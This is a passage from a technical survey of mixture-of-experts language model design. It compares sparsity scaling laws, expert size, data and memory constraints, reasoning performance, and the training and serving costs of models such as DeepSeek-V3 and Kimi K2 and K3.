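| 12.4% | 3.6 | – |
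| 6.2% | 5.2 | 1.46 |
| 3.1% | 7.2 | 1.39 |
| 1.55% | 9.4 | 1.29 |
| 0.78% | 11.2 | 1.20 |
| 0.39% | 12.6 | 1.12 |
| Limit as the ratio approaches zero | 14.5 | – |

The gains shrink because the constant 0.0163 stays fixed as A falls. When A is 12 percent, the constant is a small part of the sum in brackets, so halving A nearly halves the sum. When A is 0.4 percent, the constant makes up most of the sum, so another halving changes little. At this budget, a model with a ratio of 0.78 percent would already achieve more than three-quarters of the maximum saving.

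The data give some support for the slowdown, because the fitting procedure could have set the constant close to zero, effectively removing the ceiling, but did not. The height of the ceiling is much less certain, because it depends on ratios that nobody tested, at a budget 33 times the largest in the architecture study.

Some of the slowdown may also come from imperfect tuning. Tian and colleagues worked out the best learning rate and batch size for models with a ratio of 7.8 percent, and checked that these settings also suited ratios from 4.7 to 10.9 percent. The sparsest models in the study were far below that range. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that in small models with 10 million active parameters, doubling the ratio from 1/32 to 1/16 lowered both the best learning rate and the best batch size. Very sparse models therefore probably need higher values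 of both than the study used. Better settings would have lowered their loss and made the last few halvings look more valuable.

The multiplier also grows with compute. For the design in the worked example, the formula gives 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 7.2 at 10²², an increase of 26 percent for each tenfold rise in budget. At a ratio of 25 percent the increase is only 11 percent, so larger budgets favour sparser designs. (Whether this growth continues up to the budgets of the largest models is a separate question.)

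### A test with a trillion tokens

Tian and colleagues then tested the formula with a much larger training budget than the architecture study had used. They trained Ling-mini-beta, which they call MoE-mini in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. It has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. Each token uses 12 of 384 routed experts and one shared expert, or 3.4 percent of the total. They compared it with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

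The dense model learned faster at first, but by the end the losses differed by less than 0.01. Because both models trained on the same number of tokens, the compute saving is the ratio of their active parameters, 7.2. The formula predicts about 6.5 for a model with this ratio and Ling-mini-beta's budget of roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The two figures agree well, given that this budget is 17 times the largest in the architecture study.

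The small remaining gap in loss affects the estimated saving. If the reducible loss is around 1, a difference of 0.01 is 1 percent of it, which changes the multiplier by about 11 percent according to the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues. The paper is also inconsistent about which model finished with the lower loss. The saving could therefore be somewhat below or above 7, but 3 or 4 seems very unlikely.

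Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but each model led by a wide margin on some tests. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and Ling-mini-beta only 35.7. On HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, Ling-mini-beta led by 51.8 to 35.4. That lead is suspicious because Ling-mini-beta scored only 35.4 on the original HumanEval, which has the same problems but checks answers less strictly. The two tests probably used different prompts or settings.

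### Kimi K2 and the gain per doubling

Moonshot AI used a sparsity law of its own to design a trillion-parameter model. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes small-scale experiments in which each token used eight routed experts and one shared one, while the total number of experts varied. The training method was also different, with an optimizer called Muon in place of the more usual AdamW. (An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes in the weights.)

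The team defines sparsity as total experts divided by active ones, so a sparsity of 48 is an activation ratio of 2.1 percent. To reach a loss of 1.5, models at that sparsity needed 1.69 times less compute than models at 8, 1.39 times less than at 16, and 1.15 times less than at 32. Dividing these figures by one another gives the gain from each step:

| Change in activation ratio | Kimi K2 | Formula of Tian and colleagues |
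|---|---|---|
| 12.5% to 6.25% | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| 6.25% to 3.1% | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| 3.1% to 2.1% | 1.15 | 1.14 |

The last column is a calculation for a budget of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and experts of the size that K2 uses. The last step increases the number of experts by only half, and its value is equivalent to 1.27 for a full doubling. The Kimi results therefore show no slowdown in this range, while the formula shows a clear one.

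They are not strong evidence against a later slowdown. The two laws predict almost the same gain from the last step, and differ mainly in the gain they predict for moderately sparse models. The Kimi Team published only three ratios, without the underlying losses or any estimate of error. Differences in optimizer and training length could both explain the different totals, since K2's law describes compute-optimal models and Ant Group trained its models for longer.

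The published graph also has a curve for a sparsity of 64, but the team chose 48 because greater sparsity complicates the infrastructure. K2 has 384 experts in each MoE layer, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 256, and both models use eight routed experts per token. According to the team's scaling law, this change alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.15. But K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters to store, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, although slightly fewer of them are active.

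### How small the experts should be

Under the 2024 scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues, smaller experts always lower the loss, and only the router's growing compute limits how small they should be. In the runs by Tian and colleagues, however, the loss rose again once experts shrank below a certain size.

Much of the contradiction disappears when both results use the same unit. For the same expert, the granularity of Tian and colleagues is half that of Krajewski and colleagues, so their best value of 12 is 24 in the older unit. Expressed as a fraction of the dense block's width, the experts in four studies compare as follows:

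| Study | Smallest experts tested | Where the benefit ended |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, 2024 | 1/16 in the main runs | Nowhere in the fitted law |
| OLMoE, 2024 | 1/8 | Mostly by 1/4 |
| Tian and colleagues, 2025 | 1/32 | About 1/24 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2026 | 1/8 | About 1/4 |

The main runs of 2024 therefore stopped before the point where Tian and colleagues saw the loss start to rise. A formula fitted only to the falling part of a U-shaped curve would miss the rise. At compute budgets that both groups covered, the optimal expert size under the 2024 law, with the router's compute included, is between an eighth and a sixteenth of the dense width, which is larger than the optimum Tian and colleagues found. The two laws disagree more at large budgets, because the optimal expert size keeps shrinking as the budget grows under the 2024 law but stays the same under theirs.

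Tian and colleagues also blame the older study's use of the same training settings for every model. Load balancing may also be a cause, since poor balance made larger experts preferable in Tian and colleagues' own tests. Their models used an ordinary balancing penalty, whereas Krajewski and colleagues used expert choice, which gives every expert exactly the same load. Very small experts might keep helping if the router could spread the load evenly among them.

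The 2026 results leave the question open. Sarkar and colleagues found that loss improved as experts shrank to a quarter of the dense width, then flattened or got slightly worse at an eighth, though this change was within the noise between runs. Their fitted formula still predicts steady improvement, so it has the same weakness as the 2024 law. They do not present the formula as a universal rule about expert size.

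The exact optimal expert size matters little in practice. According to Ant Group's formula, shrinking experts from a quarter of the dense width to the best size cuts compute by a factor of about 1.38 for a model with a 3.1 percent activation ratio. Experts a sixteenth of the dense width come within 2 percent of the best efficiency multiplier, and DeepSeek-V3's experts, at a fourteenth, come within 3 percent. If the formula is right, designers had achieved nearly all the gain available from smaller experts by the end of 2024.

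### Constants or exponents

The sparsity laws are also relevant to whether MoE models' lead over dense models keeps growing. It will if loss falls with a larger exponent for MoE models than for dense ones.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* supports equal exponents by deriving an upper limit on a model's error. The limit has three terms. The first falls as the number of active parameters grows, because a bigger network can match the target more closely. The second rises with the number of active parameters per training example, because more weights need more data. The third accounts for learning where to send each token, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Balancing the first two terms gives the same exponents as for a dense model.

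This is weak evidence about real models because it sets an upper limit on error, and trained models can improve faster than the limit requires. Extra experts only raise the final version of the limit, so it can't explain the compute savings that experiments consistently find. The paper allows for larger gains when experts specialise.

Tian and colleagues' fit suggests that adding experts changes the scaling exponent as well as the constant. At an activation ratio of 3.1 percent, the multiplier grows by 26 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, which means that the MoE exponent is about 10 percent larger than the dense one. At a ratio of 25 percent, the difference is about 4 percent.

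Exponents from different laboratories are hard to compare. In Ant Group's fits, the best number of training tokens grows as compute to the power 0.458 for dense models and 0.491 for MoE models. Wan and colleagues found 0.456 for MoE models, almost the same as Ant Group's figure for dense models. Differences in data and training method can evidently affect the exponent as much as the architecture does, so comparisons within a single study are the most useful.

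Even then, the choice of formula affects the predictions at large scale. The law of Abnar and colleagues contains a term that depends only on the activation ratio, so more compute does not reduce it. With unlimited parameters and text, their formula gives a loss of 1.40 for a dense model and 1.22 for an MoE model with an activation ratio of 5 percent. The MoE model could then reach losses that no dense model could match, however much compute it used, and the multiplier would become infinite. That is implausible, because the minimum loss should depend on the text and not on the architecture. The formula is useful for comparing models within the range of the experiments, but not far beyond it.

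Sarkar and colleagues fitted nearly the same formula to their own models, but the corresponding term had the opposite sign, so sparser models have a higher minimum loss in their version. Sparser models still do better at every budget examined, but their advantage shrinks as compute grows. According to a calculation from the paper's coefficients, with experts a quarter of the dense width, halving the active share of all parameters from 10 percent to 5 percent reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.46 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.41 at 10²¹. Extrapolated to 10²³, the factor falls to 1.29.

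Ant Group's formula has the opposite trend, with the saving growing as compute increases. Halving the activation ratio from 6.2 to 3.1 percent saves a factor of 1.28 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.39 at 10²². In both laws, each successive halving saves less. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the coefficients of Sarkar and colleagues give a factor of 1.41 for the halving from 10 to 5 percent and 1.32 for the halving from 5 to 2.5.

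Neither trend with compute is well established. Sarkar and colleagues report that their data do not determine the individual coefficients of the sparsity terms, because many combinations fit almost equally well. All of their models also left at least about half of their parameters inactive, so their law provides little evidence about the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones. The direct comparisons by Tian and colleagues and by Ludziejewski and colleagues provide better evidence, and both found that this advantage grew with compute over the range they tested.

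## 2025–2026: Comparisons that also count data, memory and reasoning

The multipliers in these scaling laws account only for training compute. They assume that a laboratory can get as much text and memory as the best design needs, that a reduction in loss is equally useful however the model achieves it, and that running the finished model costs nothing. In 2025 and 2026, several groups dropped some of these assumptions. MoE models usually kept a lead over dense ones, but one group calculated that they cost more to serve.

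### More text for each active parameter

Adding experts reduces the part of the loss caused by having too few parameters, so a laboratory can use fewer active parameters and train on more tokens with the same compute.

A simplified scaling law shows the size of the effect. Suppose the reducible loss is A/N^a + B/D^a, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when the number of tokens per active parameter is (B/A)^(1/a). If a is 0.3 and the experts cut A by a quarter, that number rises by a factor of (4/3)^(1/0.3), or about 2.6.

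Charts in the appendix to the study by Abnar and colleagues suggest that a model with an activation ratio of 1 in 8 has a compute multiplier of about 3 and needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. At 1 in 32, both figures are about 6.

When the two figures are equal, a compute-optimal MoE model needs as much text as the dense one to reach the same loss, so it saves compute but does not relieve a shortage of text. The best dense model at 10²⁰ FLOPs has 660 million parameters and is trained on 25 billion tokens. The 1-in-8 model reaches the same loss with 220 million active parameters, the same number of tokens and a third of the compute. It needs more text only if the laboratory spends the whole budget on it. The best choice is then about 380 million active parameters and 43 billion tokens.

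These are rough readings. The best model sizes that Abnar and colleagues found imply a smaller appetite for text, with 2.2 times as many tokens per active parameter at a ratio of 10 percent. The joint scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues also has the appetite shrinking as budgets grow. Dividing their best token counts by their best active sizes gives:

| Training budget (FLOPs) | Dense | 8 experts | 32 experts |
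|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 5.7 | 17 | 37 |
| 10²¹ | 5.1 | 12 | 20 |
| 10²² | 4.7 | 8 | 11 |

The 32-expert model needs 6.5 times as many tokens per active parameter as the dense one at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but only 2.4 times as many at 10²². If that trend held, the supply of text would be a minor obstacle for the largest laboratories. In the fits by Tian and colleagues, however, the best token count grows slightly faster with compute for MoE models than for dense ones, so it is unclear whether the extra need for text shrinks at scale.

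### When text runs short

A laboratory with a fixed amount of text can still benefit from an MoE design. Instead of training a dense model with 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it could train an MoE model with 8 trillion parameters, 400 billion of them active, on the same text with about the same amount of computation. The MoE model would have about twenty times as many weights to store what it learns and would probably reach a lower loss, though this is not the compute-optimal way to use an MoE design.

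If training data were limited, however, an activation ratio of 5 or 10 percent might do better than 2 percent, because models learn less from each further pass over the same text. With only 2 billion tokens available, the best dense model at 10²⁰ FLOPs would have to go through them 12 times, and the best model with a 2 percent ratio 31 times. The benefit of a higher ratio is a guess based on experiments that repeated no text.

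Li and colleagues, who compare models with equal total parameters, did repeat text. Their larger models have about 6.5 billion parameters. The best MoE model has 20 percent of its parameters active: each token uses 6 of 78 routed experts, plus a shared expert as wide as those six together. The results are in bits per character, which is a measure of loss, so lower is better:

| Model | Compute (FLOPs) | Distinct tokens | Passes | Bits per character |
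|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 68 billion | 1 | 0.4736 |
| Dense | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 130 billion | 1 | 0.4594 |
| MoE | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 316 billion | 1 | 0.4543 |
| MoE | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 158 billion | 2 | 0.4549 |
| MoE | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 68 billion | 4.65 | 0.4590 |

The MoE model clearly outperformed a dense model with the same parameter count, compute and amount of distinct text. Repeating text reduced its advantage by only about a quarter compared with using fresh text, and two passes over half the text were almost as good as one pass over all of it. The MoE model even matched the dense model that had nearly twice the compute and twice the text.

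However, the dense model with equal compute is a weak baseline. It was trained on only 10.5 tokens per parameter, when about 20 would be efficient. A smaller dense model would have used the same compute better, but the comparison requires equal total size. At this size, every MoE model trained on fresh text beat the dense one, with anywhere from 9 to 53 percent of parameters active. In the earlier experiments with about 2 billion parameters, the dense model was trained on 30 tokens per parameter, and MoE models beat it only when between roughly 15 and 48 percent of their parameters were active.

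Repetition also did more harm than would be expected from the loss. After fine-tuning, the MoE model trained on fresh text scored 32.9 on MMLU, while the one trained on repeated text scored 24.6, no better than guessing on a test with four options per question. On reasoning tests, the score fell on DROP and LiveBench but rose from 35.6 to 48.9 on MuSR. Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning survived repetition, and that the fine-tuned model trained on repeated text did best of all, depends on MuSR alone.

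### Equal memory

Ludziejewski and colleagues found that an MoE model can outperform a dense model that takes up the same memory, depending on the compute budget. They trained a dense model and MoE models with two and four experts, all with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same compute. The dense model used all of its parameters on every token. The MoE models did 36 and 61 percent less arithmetic per token, respectively, so they could train on more text. They reached a lower loss, even where the dense model had trained well past its compute-optimal point.

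They derived a rule of thumb from their law. An MoE model with up to eight experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if the number of tokens it trains on is the dense model's multiplied by the number of experts. For example, a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 8 billion tokens should perform worse than a four-expert model of that size trained on 32 billion. The MoE model has an advantage in this example because it does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic in total, but their law also predicts that MoE performs better when compute is equal.

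A model in use needs memory for more than its weights. While it generates text, it keeps stored vectors for every earlier token, called the key-value cache, so that the attention layers don't have to recompute them. Ludziejewski and colleagues counted a cache of 16,000 tokens along with weights at two bytes each, and worked out the best number of experts for three common amounts of chip memory:

| Training budget (FLOPs) | 24 GB (a gaming card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
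|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

The pattern arises because a 24 GB card holds at most 12 billion parameters. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the best dense model in the paper's fit has 5.7 billion, which leaves about half the memory free for experts. At 10²³ FLOPs, a dense model with 12 billion parameters can train on 1.4 trillion tokens, or more than 100 per parameter. Using fewer parameters per token would allow training on more text, but the model hardly needs it, so it is better to use every parameter on every token.

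MoE is therefore the better choice under a memory limit when the memory is large relative to the training budget and text is plentiful. The lower rows of the table are the least certain. The largest models in the fit had 2.7 billion active parameters, and according to Li and colleagues none trained on more than 80 billion tokens, so no run can have used much more than 10²¹ FLOPs. The experts were also full-sized, and smaller ones would probably improve the MoE results.

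Abnar and colleagues found that the best share of active parameters depends on model size. Li and colleagues concluded that it doesn't, because they found that about 20 percent was best at 2, 3 and 7 billion total parameters. The two results may be compatible. In the fits by Abnar and colleagues, the best share falls as the model grows but rises as the compute budget grows. Li and colleagues trained their larger models with more compute, from 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the smallest to 2.9 × 10²¹ for the largest, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

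### Memorising and reasoning

Two models with the same loss can still differ in what they do well, as the largest Switch models did. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparsity affects memory and reasoning in the same way. They trained a family of Mixtral-like models that varied in the number of experts (8 to 256), the number each token used (2 to 16) and the vector length (three values). Every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

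Adding experts lowered the training loss and raised scores on HellaSwag and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, which consist of school-level mathematics problems, scores rose at first and then fell as the number of experts grew, even though the training loss kept falling. The turning point depended on how much computation each token received. Sparser models were better at mathematics when they had few active parameters, but worse when they had many.

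Nakamura and colleagues explain the pattern with two quantities, active computation and the number of training tokens per total parameter. At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token, and so more active computation, reasoned better. Recall kept improving as the number of tokens per parameter fell, since more parameters can hold more facts. Reasoning was best at about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens.

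Models with too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on still did worse than smaller ones after further training or with more computation per answer, though both raised scores. For the further training, Nakamura and colleagues used GSM8K's training problems and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at a problem against one another. For the extra computation, they had each model solve every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. In a second family of models, trained mostly on Python code, results on two programming tests showed the same shift towards less sparse models as active computation grew.

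These results could be due more to a shortage of text than to sparsity itself. Because the amount of text was fixed, every added expert also lowered the number of tokens per parameter, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Nakamura and colleagues say that a larger corpus might favour sparser models even for reasoning. They also found that changing the learning rate or the initial weights could produce a similar gap between training loss and mathematics scores.

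Other results fit this reading only in part. The best 6.5-billion-parameter MoE model of Li and colleagues was trained on 48 tokens per total parameter. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the dense model with nearly twice its compute on BBH (60.0 against 58.0) and GSM8K (15.5 against 13.3). With enough text, a model can therefore be fairly sparse and still reason well. But Ant Group's much sparser Ling-mini-beta, trained on 57 tokens per parameter, scored 12 points lower on BBH than a dense model with the same loss. The dense model used seven times as much computation per token, so active computation may matter separately from the amount of training text, as Nakamura and colleagues argue. If so, a multiplier measured at equal loss overstates how much computation very sparse models save on reasoning.

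### Idle experts in a model that serves many users

An expert that a token doesn't use must still stay in the chips' memory, because the next token may use it. In a busy service, it also uses up memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

A language model generates one token at a time for each user. At every step the chip reads weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Services therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chip reads the weights once for a whole batch of tokens. In a dense model with a batch of 256, the chip uses each weight it reads for 256 tokens. In DeepSeek-V3, where each token uses 8 of 256 routed experts, the same batch gives each expert only 8 tokens on average. Nearly every expert still receives some tokens, so the chips must read nearly all the weights.

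Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, turned this into a criterion. Both work at the chip maker AMD. They write s for the activation ratio and q for the number of times larger a dense model must be than the MoE model's active part to match its quality. With W for all the expert weights and B for the batch size, the argument runs as follows:

1. The active weights are sW, and each expert's weights serve Bs tokens per reading, so the MoE model reads sW/(Bs) = W/B per token.
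2. The dense model of equal quality has feed-forward weights of size qsW, and each reading serves all B tokens, so it reads qsW/B per token.
3. The MoE model therefore reads 1/(qs) times as much per token, which is more than the dense model whenever qs is less than 1.

With q at 5, the value used throughout, DeepSeek-V3 has a qs of 5/32, or about 0.16. It would read 6.4 times as much as its dense equivalent.

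qs is the size of the equally good dense model divided by the total size of the MoE model. It is below 1 when the dense model needs less storage, which is true for nearly every MoE model because a dense model of the same total size does more computation per token. The inequality is consistent with the finding by Ludziejewski and colleagues that MoE models can be more efficient to run. They compared models of equal total size, where both read about the same amount from memory and the MoE model does less arithmetic.

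Adhinarayanan and Jayasena estimated speed with a cost model that also includes arithmetic, the key-value cache and communication between chips. On 64 chips, the dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 generated text 2.1 times as fast as the MoE model with 1,000 tokens of context per user, 5.3 times as fast with 16,000, and 4.5 times as fast with 128,000. Long contexts shrink the batch because each user's cache takes up more memory. Idle experts also take up memory, but this shrinks the batch only slightly. At 128,000 tokens, the MoE model had room for 244 users and the dense one for 267. Most of the speed gap came from dividing the batch among experts.

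The lead disappeared at 16 million tokens of context, where only one user fits. With a single user, the MoE model reads only the few experts the current token needs, and the formula above no longer applies. The same would be true for someone running a model alone on their own computer, if all the experts fit in memory.

The value of q is the weak point. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena derived it using a scaling law that ignores the irreducible loss. They got 5.3 and 3.7 from older MoE models with 350 million and 1.3 billion active parameters, respectively. A q of 5 would make DeepSeek-V3 equivalent to a dense model with only about 105 billion parameters. That seems too small, since DeepSeek-V3 beat the dense Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though better training data may explain part of its lead.

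Ling-mini-beta, whose activation ratio is close to DeepSeek-V3's, matched a dense model 7.2 times its active size. At the same ratio, DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would match a dense model of about 270 billion. That model would still read less per token than DeepSeek-V3, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 6.4, and its arithmetic would take 2.5 times as long as the smaller dense model's. With short contexts, the extra arithmetic would make it slower than the MoE model. In the cost model, the smaller dense model takes 10 units of time per token, nearly all for arithmetic, and the MoE model takes about 20, mostly for communication. The larger dense model would take about 25.

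The result is also a calculation, not a measurement on real chips. It limits a service to spreading each layer's experts over eight chips, whereas DeepSeek used 64 in training. A wider spread would let each expert serve more users at once but require more communication. The inequality predicts speed imperfectly even within the cost model. Grok-1, a model from xAI with eight large experts, has a qs of 1.25, which should favour MoE, but its dense equivalent still came out 1.6 times as fast. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena suggest that laboratories train MoE models and then distil them, which means training a dense model to imitate the MoE model and serving the dense model instead.

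### Time lost outside matrix multiplication

Training has similar overheads, and these have been measured. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication, which does the useful arithmetic, takes about 70 percent of the running time for the dense Llama 3 405B and under 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The rest goes to several things:

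- Moving tokens between chips can take up to 60 percent of training time if engineers do nothing about it. Faster communication software brings this down to 30 or 40 percent, and doing other work during the transfers brings it below 5 percent.
- Choosing experts and sorting tokens by expert adds about 9 percent to the time of a layer, even after tuning.
- The processor that issues instructions to the chips can't keep up with so many small operations, and leaves gaps between them.

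The multiplications are also less efficient. Each of DeepSeek-V3's experts gets about 128 tokens at a time, but the chips need thousands to reach full speed. Hiding the communication ties up part of each chip, which makes the multiplications about 20 percent less efficient. NVIDIA forced the router to spread tokens evenly in its benchmarks, so a real run with uneven loads could be slower.

Communication was the main problem on H100 chips, which have fast links only within groups of eight. On the newer GB200 systems, which link 72 chips, that problem largely disappeared, and issuing instructions became the bottleneck.

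### From FLOPs to money

These figures allow a rough conversion from FLOPs to chip time. If multiplications ran equally fast in both kinds of model, the difference in the share of time they take would multiply an MoE model's advantage by 50/70, or 0.71. Including the 20 percent loss of efficiency lowers that factor to 0.57. A 7-fold advantage in FLOPs would then be a 4- to 5-fold advantage in chip time, and also in money for a laboratory that rents chips by the hour. OLMoE's measured speeds imply a similar factor of 0.63. The estimate is crude because Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in much more than whether they use experts.

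The cost of serving an MoE model could cancel the remaining saving on training. Suppose a dense model costs $100 million to train and an equally good MoE model costs $20 million. If the MoE model were 4.5 times as expensive to serve, as Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate for long contexts, it would cost more overall once serving the dense model cost more than about $23 million. With their short-context figure of 2.1 times, the threshold would be about $73 million. Popular models probably cost more than $73 million to serve. Yet Nakamura and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all use MoE. Their developers pay for serving as well as training, which suggests that the real penalty is smaller than the cost model implies.

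The savings in money have probably also grown more slowly than the savings in FLOPs. Since 2024, designers have reduced FLOPs mainly by making models sparser and experts smaller. Both changes leave each expert with fewer tokens or smaller multiplications, and using more experts per token increases the traffic between chips. (Latent experts, which work on shortened vectors, are one attempt to reduce that traffic.)

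## 2025–2026: Trillion-parameter models and the return of the communication problem

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 passed a trillion parameters in July 2025, and Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion a year later. The number of experts in each layer more than doubled, yet each token uses a slightly larger share of K3's parameters than of K2's. Part of the reason is the time needed to move tokens between chips, which in 2020 was already more than a third of the running time of some GShard layers. Using more experts per token increases that traffic. In January 2026 NVIDIA proposed shortening the vectors that the experts receive, and K3 uses a version of that design.

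### Expert counts and active shares since Mixtral

The table covers some of the best-known open models. The activation ratio includes only routed experts, and the last column is active parameters divided by total parameters.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts | Used per token | Activation ratio | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 | 25% | 28% |
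| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | – | – | – | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Tencent Hy4-preview | 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | – | – | – | 6.4% |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | – | – | – | 5.1% |
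| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | – | – | – | 4.9% |

The active share fell ninefold between Mixtral and K2 and then stopped falling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches K2, and the later models in the table all have higher active shares. Neither *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) nor *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives expert counts for the model it describes.

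The active share of parameters has not generally fallen in smaller models either. It rose from 3.8 percent in Qwen3 Next to 4.8 percent in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, based on the sizes listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters all activate about 10 percent of their parameters.

The activation ratio is still falling in some models, but slowly. *GC-MoE on SM120* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as using 6 of 384 routed experts per token, or 1.6 percent. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses 8 of 256, as DeepSeek-V3 did in 2024. Moving from K2's ratio to K3's would reduce compute by only about 5 percent, according to the sparsity law that the Kimi Team fitted for K2.

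K3's two ratios moved in opposite directions because the parts of the model that process every token grew so much. Nearly all the weights in these models belong to routed experts, so the router selects about 1/48 of K2's 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, or 22 billion. That leaves 11 billion active parameters for attention, the shared expert and everything else. In K3 the router selects about 1/56 of 2.78 trillion, or 50 billion, which leaves about 55 billion. The always-active part grew fivefold, while the whole model grew 2.7-fold. K3 has 93 layers to K2's 61, and 96 attention heads per layer to K2's 64. Moonshot put much of the extra computation outside the routed experts, which would help with reasoning if Nakamura and colleagues are right about the value of active computation.

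### What closed laboratories have disclosed

All the models in the table have open weights. Closed laboratories say much less about their designs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is an MoE model, but Google has not published its size.

Meta's Muse Spark began, unusually, as a closed model. Meta withheld the parameter count and architecture of version 1.1, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, but released the weights of version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Version 1.2 has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active, so it is less sparse than K2. Such figures are rarely available for a model from a proprietary line, but one model can't show what other closed laboratories do. Moonshot acknowledges in its K3 announcement (Kimi, 2026) that K3 still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the sparsity of those models could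 be quite different.

Muse Spark Open also runs on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, a setup that makes good use of sparsity. The model takes up 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight, but generating a token for a single user requires reading only about 42 of them. At the 1.2 terabytes per second that Meta gives for these machines, this takes 35 milliseconds, compared with 680 for a dense model of the same size. The benefit is much smaller for a large service.

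### Traffic, small batches and uneven loads

In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) worked out what limits serving a model at large scale. Their example was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token. They assumed it runs on 64 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, so each chip holds two experts from every layer.

When the service has many users, traffic is the main cost. Each token's vector has to travel to eight experts, and eight results have to travel back. The amount of data is

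tokens × experts used per token × vector length

The formula does not include the total number of experts or an expert's hidden width. Adding experts therefore does not in itself increase traffic if each token still uses the same number of them, but splitting experts into smaller ones does, because each token is then sent to more of them.

Elango and colleagues estimate that communication takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. That is too high, because they count one matrix multiplication per expert, and Qwen3's experts have three. Counting all three lowers the ratio to about 3. The estimate also assumes that the chips multiply at full speed, so it understates the arithmetic time. Communication still adds a lot of time unless engineers can overlap it with other work.

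When replies must be fast, the service can't wait to collect a large batch, and the limit becomes the time to read the weights. A GB200 can do about 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Elango and colleagues calculate that an expert needs at least 1,418 tokens at a time to keep the chip busy, while services of this kind typically have a few hundred. (Their formula treats a 4-bit weight as a whole byte. At half a byte, the threshold is about 430 tokens.)

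Sparsity raises the batch size needed to reach that threshold. Qwen3 activates 1 in 16 experts for each token, so giving every expert 430 tokens requires a batch of about 6,900 tokens. K3 activates 1 in 56, and with experts of the same shape it would need about 24,000.

The load also becomes more uneven when each expert receives fewer tokens, even if the router is unbiased. Suppose 4,096 tokens reach a layer and the router selects experts for each one at random. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts per token, an expert receives 1,024 tokens on average, and the busiest receives about 4 percent more than that. In K3, which uses 16 of 896, the average is 73, and the busiest expert receives about 40 percent more.

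Some developers have chosen larger experts for this reason. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers used a lower granularity than the theoretical optimum because Tian and colleagues had found that larger experts do better when the load is uneven. Others have worked on the balancing itself. *ID Balancing* (2026) adapts PID control, a feedback method common in industrial machinery, to extremely sparse models.

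### Running the experts on shorter vectors

NVIDIA's LatentMoE reduces the resources each expert needs and uses the savings to add more experts. It does this by shortening the vector that the routed experts receive for each token. Elango and colleagues chose this over using fewer or narrower experts per token because they expected quality to suffer if each token had fewer hidden units. They call the shortened vector "latent", and all the routed experts in a layer share the matrices that create it and expand it again.

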